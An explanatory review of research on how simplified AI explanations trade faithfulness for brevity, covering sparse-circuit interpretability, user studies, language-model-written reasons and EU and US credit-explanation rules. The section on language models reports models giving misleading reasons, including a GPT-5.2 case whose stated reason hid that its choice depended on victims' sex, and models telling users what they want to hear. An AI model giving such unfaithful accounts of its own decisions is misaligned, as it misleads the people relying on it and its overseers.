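Finding a circuit inside a sparse model is another simplification, though, and it can also lose faithfulness. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit that did a nonsense task the model had never been trained on, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and found one of about 30 units with over 95 per cent accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 units. So searching for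 a small circuit that gets the right answers can produce a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

Another of his tests involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The examples he used to find the circuit always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Sentences with two male or two female names separate these strategies. The complete model got 81 per cent of them right, so it can't have been relying on the opposite gender to the second name. But many of the 77 circuits that had passed on the original examples assigned the correct word a probability of almost zero.

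Drori blames the search method, not the sparse training. Gao and colleagues froze the unused units at their average values, but Drori switched them off completely because this gave smaller circuits. He now thinks freezing them might have been more faithful, though the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would then have needed about 100 units. The circuits for Python code may still be right, and the successful prediction about long lists is good evidence for one of them. But Drori's results show that a small circuit that gives the right answers needs a test of that kind before anyone relies on it.

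*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that, leaving aside the zero weights, which need no explanation, researchers can individually explain a substantial share of the weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports the same limitations in size and computing requirements that Gao and colleagues described a year earlier.

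Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two sets of activations. In early tests, changing the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other kind of quotation mark. To limit the resources needed, they suggest doing this only for a narrow and important kind of behaviour, such as deception, and leaving the rest of the model unexplained.

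## Do simpler explanations help people or mislead them?

Rank agreement and reconstruction error measure how far a simplified explanation departs from the model, but they don't measure its effect on readers. A loss of faithfulness matters mainly because of what readers then believe and do. Researchers have studied this by giving people explanations of different sizes and tasks such as working out how a system makes its choices, applying its rules or catching its mistakes.

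### A music recommender explained in four ways

In one of the earlier experiments, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separated two ways of simplifying. An explanation can describe part of a system accurately and omit the rest, or it can cover the whole system too crudely to be accurate. They call coverage of the whole "completeness" and the accuracy of each part "soundness", which is close to what this literature usually calls faithfulness.

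They built a system that recommended songs. It chose artists by finding people with similar taste among about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, and then chose songs with 100 decision trees that voted on each one. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs each. They had printed explanations in front of them, and after every song a researcher asked why they thought the system had picked it. Everyone had a list of the features the system could use, but the other explanations differed between four groups:

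| Group | Reason for each song | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, a chart of the whole process |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the system's certainty |
| Accurate but incomplete | A sample of the 100 trees | Five similar listeners |
| Complete but crude | A tree with a single question | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, a chart of the whole process |

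Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding as the number of correct statements they made about the system minus the number of wrong ones. They expected the first group to be overwhelmed by detail and the medium group to do best. Instead, three of the four highest scores came from the first group, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom.

Coverage seemed to help more than accuracy did. The two groups with complete explanations made more correct mentions of features the system used (5.5 per person, against 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer wrong mentions of features it didn't use (4.6 against 6.3). The two groups with a sample of the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the other two. Those who had the real trees and little else had some of the worst scores, perhaps because they focused on the trees and ignored the rest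 of the process.

The single-question trees made people suspicious. When loudness was the only reason given for song after song, one participant couldn't understand "why it keeps going back to that". The three lowest trust scores all came from the group shown these trees. Their distrust was justified, since one question can't represent 100 trees, but the repetition helped them notice the problem. Dana gets only one letter, so there are no others to compare it with and no repetition to notice.

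Each group had only four or five people, so these differences are suggestive at best. Because the participants had plenty of time and a researcher beside them, the study is better evidence of what people can learn from reading a long explanation than of what they would do with one at home.

### The time it takes to apply a rule

Two later experiments had enough participants to measure how much harder longer explanations are to use. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) wrote sets of rules that supposedly came from a machine-learning system and recommended food or medicine for aliens. One rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy. Participants saw the rules, some facts about an alien and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules.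 The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of 452. Nearly all of the others had failed the practice questions.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 new participants, kept 367 of them, and added two tasks to the experiment. In one, participants worked out the recommendation themselves. In the other, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would make a correct recommendation wrong or a wrong one correct.

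Both teams estimated how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer:

| Change to the rules | 2018: food / medicine | 2019: food / medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 15.3 / 11.8 | 7.9 / 13.0 |

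In the 2019 study, going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds. Repeated conditions had no statistically significant effect. Each extra line added about three times as much time in the 2018 study, so a bank could not treat these figures as constants. But in both studies, a new concept added more time than an extra line.

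The last row shows that people were slower when a recurring combination of conditions had a name, as when the bank defines "strained" applicants once and then uses the word in its rules. Both teams had expected the names to make people faster. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions may make the rules harder to scan, since the reader has to find both the definition and the rule that uses it. However, each name appeared only twice in their rules, and a loan officer who used the word "strained" every day would no longer need to look it up.

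Longer rules made people slower but hardly less accurate. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy from any of the changes in the table, and Narayanan and colleagues found few. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. The practice questions may also have kept some errors out of the results. They screened out people who were rushing, but perhaps also people who couldn't follow such rules at all and might have struggled most with the long versions.

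The type of question affected accuracy more than the length of the rules did. People were wrong more often when asked about a changed fact than when asked for a recommendation, and they took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer. Dana's question about what would have to change for her to get the loan is of the harder type.

These experiments are good evidence that brevity saves effort. They don't test its main drawback, which is that a short explanation can mislead people by leaving things out. The rules described the imaginary system completely, so a set of two rules described a simpler system than a set of ten did, and was not a shortened account of a more complex one.

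### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) kept a model's predictions the same and changed only how they presented the model. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants used the model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used all eight for some participants and only the number of bathrooms and the floor area for others. Some participants saw the weights in the model's formula, and others saw a black box.

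The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The rest guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the formula with two features were the best at guessing the model's predictions, while those who saw the formula with eight features were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

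This is strong evidence that shorter explanations help people predict a model's output. The longer formula was enough to calculate the prediction exactly, but people couldn't use it in their heads. The short formula was easy to memorise, and in a pilot study, people who had seen it made first guesses about new apartments that were close to the model's predictions.

Being able to anticipate the model's estimates didn't lead people to use them better. On ordinary apartments, people with the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than those with the eight-feature black box. People would have done better to copy the model, because their own estimates were less accurate on average.

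The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who saw the model as a black box. This shows that even a formula with only two weights can distract people from the case they are judging. It is not evidence that short explanations are worse than long ones, because the number of features had no strong effect.

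Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. People who saw the weights may have been too busy with them to notice the apartment's odd layout. They had also just guessed the high price the model would give, which may have raised their own estimate. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and the difference between the formula and the black box disappeared. A fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only two-feature models and did not ask people to guess the model's price. The difference came back, but it largely disappeared again when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

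A loan officer could run into the same problem. With the bank's small decision tree, she could quickly confirm that Dana was refused because her file shows a recent missed payment and an income under £40,000. But she might not notice that the missed payment belongs to another customer with a similar name.

Two other results suggest that more detail does little or nothing to help people judge a model's quality. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affected people's ability to pick out the more accurate model. Lage and colleagues also cite research by Bussone and colleagues on software that advises doctors. Overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the software too much, while short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.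 So more detail can also mislead people, by making a system look more dependable than it is.

### What people read into an explanation

Unlike these experiments, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2025) asked people what an explanation had left out. The participants were 200 adults in the United Kingdom, 79 per cent of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They saw explanations of models that predict whether a patient's risk of a chronic disease is high or low. For 101 of them, the model was a formula that used seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). For the other 99, it was a decision tree that used three.

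Both models were simple enough to print in full, so Xuan and colleagues could make sure that every explanation was faithful. Any false belief would then come from the reader's interpretation and not from a bad approximation. Each participant saw four explanations in random order:

- a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall
- a decision-surface plot, which shows how one patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary and the rest stay fixed
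- a counterfactual, such as "Had your Glucose been 150 and BMI been 30", the prediction would have been low risk
- the model itself, as a formula with its weights or as a tree

Each came with a different patient and disease, so that people couldn't carry over what they had learned from the previous one.

Participants then judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only the first, though the second was on a closely related topic. For the bar chart, one of the second statements was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart shows how much the model uses each measurement but not whether higher values raise or lower the predicted risk, so the correct answer was "impossible to infer". For the plot and the counterfactual, the second statement was about whether the two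 measurements shown were the most important.

| Explanation | Correct about what it contained | Recognised what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-surface plot | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

(The paper gives the 39 per cent directly. The three approximate figures follow from its regression coefficients.)

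The plot and the bar chart were the easiest to understand, both by these scores and by people's own ratings, but people also over-interpreted them the most. About three-quarters of people drew an unsupported conclusion from the plot, and about four-fifths did from the bar chart.

People were also too sure of these conclusions. On the first kind of statement, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who didn't. But on the second kind, people who believed they could tell were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't. This difference was statistically significant for the bar chart and the full model, but not for the plot or the counterfactual.

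The counterfactual was the shortest of the four explanations, but only about half of the participants understood even what it contained. Participants rated it harder to understand than the plot and the chart, and they found its level of detail less sufficient than that of any other explanation. This weakens the argument that counterfactuals suit laypeople because they are brief, and it shows that an explanation can be sparse without being comprehensible.

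Xuan and colleagues conclude that the more comprehensible an explanation was, the more people misinterpreted it, but their data support a weaker claim. People over-interpreted the counterfactual significantly less than the other three explanations, but they did not over-interpret the plot or the chart significantly more than the full model, which they found hard to understand. Participants who understood more, as measured by the first kind of statement, did not over-interpret more often either. They were about as bad at recognising omissions as those who understood less.

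The format of the test may also have lowered the scores. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of each person's eight statements, but people chose it less than twice on average. They may have avoided it because it sounds like giving up. Some may have judged the statement about BMI from what they knew about diabetes instead of from the chart. These problems make it hard to say exactly how often people over-interpret explanations in ordinary life, but they don't overturn the main finding that understanding an explanation did little to stop people from reading too much into it.

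Participants with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored better on what the explanations contained, but not significantly better on what they left out. Participants with more education scored better on both. Few participants knew much about machine learning, so the experiment can't show whether developers make the same mistakes.

### How a true sentence can mislead

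The bail model's explanations misled law students because they misrepresented which features the model used. A letter to Dana could mislead her even if everything in it were true. Suppose the bank writes, "Had your income been £33,000, you would have got the loan." This is true, because each £1,000 of income adds 0.01 to her score, so another £6,000 would raise it from 0.54 to 0.60, which is just enough. The sentence is also faithful to the model and as short as a counterfactual can be.

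Dana may well conclude that her income was the main reason for the refusal, although the missed payment counted twice as much against her. If the bank recorded that missed payment by mistake, she has no reason to look for the error. Asking her whether she understood the letter wouldn't reveal the problem, because she could repeat its contents perfectly.

A chart of how much each factor affects the model's scores across all applicants could mislead her in a different way. If years at the same address ranked high, she might assume that her nine years had counted against her, when they had raised her score by 0.03.

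In both cases, Dana fills a gap with a reasonable guess and then treats the guess as part of what the bank told her. Readers may be less likely to realize that they could be missing something when an explanation is easy than when it is difficult. This is a plausible reason for the overconfidence that Xuan and colleagues observed, although they didn't test the cause.

Completeness alone doesn't prevent this. Every participant in the music experiment had a full list of the system's inputs, yet they all assumed at some point that it used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One read the list several times and still asked whether the system took lyrics into account.

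Adding a second short statement can sometimes help more than giving a long list. In a study by Bove and colleagues, cited by Xuan and colleagues, people understood a decision better and were more satisfied when they got several counterfactuals. If Dana's letter added that she would also have got the loan had her last missed payment been 14 months ago, she could no longer conclude that her income was the only obstacle.

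### Reasons written by language models

Language models have made it easy to produce readable explanations. A bank could give Dana's file to a model and ask for a decision and a two-sentence explanation. The explanation would probably be plausible, but the way the model writes it doesn't guarantee that it is faithful to how the model reached the decision.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these written reasons are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. A model may give a coherent but misleading reason because it tends to tell users what they want to hear, or because it makes things up. It can also give different answers and reasons when someone asks the same question twice, so a single run is weak evidence about whether its reasons are faithful. Asking for a reason can also make the answers less accurate.

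Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much the reasons reveal. They gave a second language model a question and the first model's answer, and had it predict the first model's answer to a similar question. They then repeated the test with the first model's reason included. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the reason delivers:

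(accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions are right 80 per cent of the time without the reason and 86 per cent with it, the reason provides 30 per cent of the possible improvement (6 of 20 percentage points).

One study tested 18 models, including leading ones from late 2025, on 7,000 pairs of questions about patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas. Five models tried to predict the answers, and the reasons given by every tested model helped them, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent. However, 5 to 15 per cent of the reasons were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicted the wrong answer after reading them. The smallest models gave highly misleading reasons most often.

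OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading reasons. In an imaginary traffic accident, it had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. The men died both times, so the choice depended on the victims' sex, which the explanation left out. The explanation was short and easy to follow, but anyone who believed it would have predicted the second choice wrongly.

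Most of the benefit also came from information that another model could supply. Mayne and colleagues replaced each reason with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer, and the scores kept about nine-tenths of their value. Two models may give the same answer for the same reason, but much of the benefit may have come from having a sensible argument for the answer. The models' own reasons were still consistently better, by two to four percentage points, which suggests that they contain some information about how the models reach their answers.

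Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a similar test to compare different forms of explanation. Three smaller language models answered questions about short passages, and a separate model tried to predict their answers to other questions about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

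| Explanation | Improvement |
|---|---|
| The most influential word or phrase in the passage | −1 to +1 |
| A fluent sentence that a language model wrote from the influential parts | 2 |
| A concise reason that the model gave after its answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage, in a fixed template | 10 to 17 |
| Step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote before its answer | 18 to 24 |

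The shortest explanation added almost nothing, and the two polished ones added little. Quoting three influential sentences instead of one raised the average improvement from 14 to 17 points. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to turn technical explanations into narratives for different readers. Hong and Roth's results are a reason to check that such a narrative keeps the information that made the original useful.

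Much of the advantage of the step-by-step reasoning may come from what it reveals about the passage. One model's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18 points on average, compared with 24 for its own answers. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from the reasoning accurately describing how the model works.

Both studies used language models as readers, which limits what they can show about brevity. A language model can process a full page of reasoning, but a loan officer with a customer waiting may stop after two lines. The results measure how much useful information the text contains, but not how much a person would take in.

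### When brevity helps

Short explanations help most clearly when people apply a rule or predict a model's usual output, provided the explanations are accurate for the cases at hand. The extra seconds per concept and the poor results with the eight-feature formula both support this. The results for hurried readers in the experiment with alien patients do too, though the benefit appeared only in the top-scoring half.

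Drawing conclusions about something the explanation doesn't mention is more dangerous. The sparse explanations in the alien experiment left out a forbidden trait, and GPT-5.2's reason left out the role of sex. Reading the explanations more carefully would not have been enough to find what was missing in either case. An explanation's length seems to matter less for catching a model's mistakes than whether people look properly at the case.

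The evidence that short explanations mislead people more than long ones is still indirect. Xuan and colleagues compared a chart, a plot, a sentence and a full model, which differ in much more than length. A direct test would give people three, ten or all 40 of the contributions to Dana's score, then ask them to predict the model's decisions and to say which questions can't be answered from the list.

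Until someone runs that test, the consequences of a mistake are a better guide to how simple an explanation should be than a general rule. An officer who reads 200 explanations a day would save 80 minutes if each took 24 seconds less, and colleagues may catch some of her errors. Dana, who reads one letter, would gain almost nothing from saving 24 seconds, while a wrong guess about why the bank refused her could delay her by months.

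## Designing and regulating explanations for several readers

Dana's bank may not be free to weigh those consequences itself, because the law often specifies what a lender must tell a refused applicant. Rules in the European Union and the United States require explanations to be both short and accurate, but mostly leave lenders to work out how to write them.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

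An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, so its answer couldn't explain why the operator had turned her down.

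Her case led to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions, and an Austrian court had asked what this phrase requires. Its expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after her assessment, so that CK could check the calculation.

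The Court of Justice ruled that a company has to explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because people can't readily understand either. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its model is complicated.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does. But the explanation must also let her understand which of her data the company used. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the ruling, adds that she should understand how the company used them. A letter telling Dana only that she would have got the loan if her missed payment had been older might therefore not be enough, since it doesn't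 reveal that the bank also used her income.

### Four reasons, as long as they are the real ones

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, though the regulation doesn't set a number.

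The commentary is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness, and the lender can't omit a principal reason. If the bank told Dana only about her missed payment, it would probably break this rule, because with an average income she would have scored 0.60 and got the loan.

Another US law requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. These factors explain the score rather than the lender's decision, so under the commentary they don't count as reasons for the refusal.

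Lenders can choose the reasons in more than one way. They can compare each part of the applicant's score with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose the bank's model is linear and applicants who just passed average 0.61. The table shows how far each feature moves the score from the overall average of 0.74:

| Feature | Dana | Applicants who just passed | Difference |
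|---|---|---|---|
| Last missed payment | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Income | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Recent credit applications | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Years at the same address | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| The other 36 features | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.07 |

Compared with all applicants, Dana's missed payment hurt her application most. Compared with people who just passed, her income hurt it most, because many of them had missed payments too. Both comparisons are accurate. If the bank gives her only one reason, it depends on which comparison the bank chose, but if the bank gives three, they are the same either way.

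The commentary also lets lenders name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example of an acceptable reason, but an applicant can't tell from it whether the car was too old or too new. They could tell from the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested.

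### The newer European right and its two dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

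Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The bank's model refused Dana automatically, so in the EU she would rely on the GDPR. Article 86 should matter more when a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing a score.

The date from which people can use the right is less clear. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) said the right would apply from 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the general starting date stayed at 2 August 2026, but the requirements for many high-risk systems moved to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

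The amendment, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally already applies. But the amendment does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the right depends on that classification. A refused applicant may therefore be unable to use this right until December 2027. Even then, the Act covers systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, except that public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps an old model unchanged might never owe an explanation under Article 86.

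The European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines on what Article 86 requires. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should carry over from the GDPR, and that an explanation must let people recognise a breach of their rights. BEUC thinks applicants should learn the system's purpose, which data it used, how it reached the result and whether a human oversaw it effectively. This is a good argument, since a right to complain is of little use to someone who can't tell that anything went wrong. But a letter covering all of this would be much longer than one with three reasons.

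### Whether anyone can meet both demands

All three rules combine brevity with accuracy, although Article 86 does so less explicitly:

| Rule | Brevity and clarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it | Concise and intelligible | The procedure actually applied |
| Regulation B, with its commentary | More than four reasons unlikely to help | Factors actually scored, with no principal reason left out |
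| AI Act, Article 86 | Clear and meaningful | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

*The Limits of AI Explainability* applies its proof to regulation. It argues that when a model is too complex for people to grasp, no law can enforce a demand that explanations be both readable and faithful beyond a certain level. The paper also objects to rules that require full explainability without specifying how much error is acceptable.

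The first argument doesn't undermine these three rules, because none of them requires an explanation of everything the model does. The objection about error is harder to answer. The phrases "principal reasons" and "main elements" don't specify whether an explanation may differ from the model's score by 0.01 or by 0.05, so the bank has to set that limit itself.

### A short letter with more detail behind it

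One way to meet both demands is to put a short explanation first and offer more detail to anyone who asks. Dana's letter might read:

> We refused your application because of a missed payment four months ago, your income of £27,000 and three credit applications in the past six months. You would have got the loan if your last missed payment had been 14 months ago, or if your income had been £33,000. Our model also used 37 other facts about you. Together they slightly raised your score, and each changed it by at most a quarter as much as the missed payment did. You can ask us for the full list.

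If Dana asks for more, the bank can send the contributions of all 40 features and the value it holds for each. She might then discover that the bank has recorded the wrong income or attributed someone else's missed payment to her. A regulator would need a further layer, with access to the model itself, to check whether the bank treats applicants lawfully. An engineer would start with that layer and might never read the letter.

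Deeper layers can add facts to the letter, but the layers work only if they don't contradict each other. If the letter called income the main reason for Dana's low score but the full list showed that the missed payment had counted twice as much, the bank would need to correct the letter. Software can check for such contradictions before the bank sends anything.

Dana learns what the letter leaves out from the sentences about the other 37 features. Knowing only their combined effect wouldn't be enough, because large effects can cancel out. If one omitted feature had added 0.20 to her score and another had subtracted 0.19, their total effect would be only 0.01, but the letter would have omitted the two most important features. So the letter also gives an upper limit on the size of any single omitted effect.

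The case for a plain statement like this is that people read too much into easy explanations, and that both experts and end users gave high ratings to explanations that state their limits. It might not work, since even a full list of inputs didn't prevent such mistakes in the music experiment. The bank would have to test the wording by asking readers what they can and can't conclude from the letter.

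### Letting accuracy set the length

A bank could set a fixed sparsity budget and give every applicant three reasons. This would suit Dana, but in some refusals no three causes stand out. Suppose another applicant, Omar, is slightly below average on eight features, each of which lowers his score by 0.02. He scores 0.74 − 0.16 = 0.58, below the pass mark of 0.60, and the bank refuses him. Three of these features would lower his score only to 0.68, and seven would lower it to exactly 0.60, which is still enough for a loan, so it takes all eight to explain the refusal.

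The alternative is to set a minimum level of faithfulness and use the shortest explanation that reaches it, as effective complexity does. For refusals, the bank could also require the stated reasons to be enough to bring an average applicant's score below the pass mark. Dana's explanation would then need at least two reasons, and Omar's eight.

If the bank instead minimised the sum of unfaithfulness and a penalty for length, a large enough reduction in length could offset any amount of error.

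Eight reasons would be twice as many as the US commentary considers useful. The bank could shorten Omar's list by grouping related features. For example, three of the eight might concern his payment history, three his debts and two his employment. A letter with those three headings would account for the full 0.16, and he could ask for details of each. But "your debts" gives him less idea of what to change than "your credit card balance is £4,000", and US law requires specific reasons. The bank might do better to list all eight and say that no single one was decisive.

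### Giving each role a score

The bank also has to decide which form of explanation each reader gets. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, propose a formula for this choice. They apply it to a European bank's system that uses 87 features to check about 4.2 million card payments a day for fraud.

They rate each explanation method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, based on a review of the literature, and then combine the ratings into scores for different stakeholders:

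user score = 0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability

developer score = 0.5 × fidelity + 0.4 × usefulness for debugging + 0.1 × efficiency

Actionability is how well an explanation shows people what they can do. A third score, for compliance staff and regulators, is weighted 60 per cent on how easy the explanation is to audit and 40 per cent on how easy it is to trace.

SHAP is rated 3 for both comprehensibility and actionability, so its user score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.0. Its ratings for fidelity, debugging and efficiency are 5, 5 and 4, so its developer score is 2.5 + 2.0 + 0.4 = 4.9. The paper prints 4.70, which doesn't follow from its formula. Counterfactuals have the top rating of 5 on both user properties, so their user score is 5.0, but their developer ratings of 4, 3 and 3 give a score of 3.5.

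| Method | Users | Developers | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.0 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Decision-tree surrogate | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Similar past cases | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Mestre and colleagues chose the weights themselves and did not derive them from a survey or experiment. The user formula gives fidelity no weight, and the developer formula gives comprehensibility none. The method therefore assumes the difference that the table appears to show between the explanations users and developers need. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, however, end users rated faithfulness above every other criterion.

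The scores change considerably with other weights. If the user score were the plain average of comprehensibility, actionability and fidelity, SHAP would get 3.7 and counterfactuals 4.7, which halves the gap. If the developer score averaged fidelity, debugging and comprehensibility, SHAP would lead 4.3 to 4.0 instead of 4.9 to 3.5. The original user formula would also give a perfect 5.0 to a method that invented clear, practical advice with no connection to the model.

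The ratings can also be questioned. Counterfactuals receive the top rating for comprehensibility, but only about half of the participants in Xuan and colleagues' experiment understood what a counterfactual contained.

To choose a method overall, Mestre and colleagues raise the compliance scores by 15 per cent and the user scores by 10 per cent, because the system can block payments without human approval. They cap the results at 5, then weight compliance and users at 40 per cent each and developers at 20 per cent. With the corrected figure for SHAP, the surrogate scores 3.90, SHAP 3.86 and counterfactuals 3.80. These differences are too small to support a choice. If all three groups had equal weight, SHAP would lead with 4.04, ahead of the surrogate with 3.89.

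They report that an earlier application to staff turnover led to similar recommendations, which they take as preliminary evidence that the approach generalises. But both applications used the same formulas and mostly the same ratings, so similar results were likely whether or not the weights were right.

The formula is still useful for making a bank's priorities explicit. An engineer who thinks users care about fidelity can change a weight and see how the result changes, which is harder to do with an unstated belief that customers like simple explanations. But the bank should get the weights from its own readers.

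### One explanation for three groups of staff

Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, consulted the people who would read the explanations. They worked with a car manufacturer whose model suggests how much the company should contribute, as goodwill, to the labour and parts for a customer's repair. Assessors had been reluctant to rely on the model because they couldn't see the reasons for its suggestions.

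The researchers showed SHAP explanations in four forms, including text and graphics, to 23 people at the company. Eleven were assessors, six were engineers who built the system, and six were people who scrutinise it, such as managers and business specialists.

Participants most often preferred a text version that also described the decision logic. About half of all participants and almost two-thirds of the assessors chose it, compared with the quarter expected by chance. The confidence intervals are wide, at 31 to 69 per cent for all participants and 39 to 90 per cent for the assessors. The text ranked the features without showing how much each had contributed, so many people preferred a format with less information than the graphics could give.

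The typical participant agreed that the explanation increased their trust, would help them finish faster and would lead them to follow the model's suggestion. Haas and colleagues found no significant differences between the three groups on these questions. This suggests that a company doesn't always need a separate explanation for each role. But with only six people in two of the groups, the study could have detected only large differences.

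It also measured what people said and not how well they worked. Following a suggestion because of its explanation is good only if the suggestion is right, and Haas and colleagues warn that greater trust could lead assessors to rely on the system too much. They did check separately that the explanations were faithful and stable, which makes the increase in trust less worrying than it was in the bail experiment. (BMW funded the study and employed two of its authors.)

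The researchers expected staff to like explanations in the form of rules, since the company already used a rule-based system. Staff did not, and the researchers now suspect that bad experiences with that system, which was ten years old and had become very complicated, put them off. The researchers also expected managers and business specialists to want an overview of the whole model, but people in every group preferred to look at individual cases. A formula with weights chosen in advance would have included both mistaken expectations.

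The study shows that one explanation can suit several kinds of employee, but no car dealers or customers took part, so it does not show that the explanation would suit the person whose repair bill is at stake. Haas and colleagues thought counterfactuals might appeal to dealers and customers, because these would show them how to change a request to get the largest payment. A company might hesitate to offer counterfactuals for the same reason.

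### When the short version is all that people get

Layered and role-specific designs carry a particular risk for people like Dana. If most applicants never ask for more than the short letter, the readers least able to check an explanation get the least detail.

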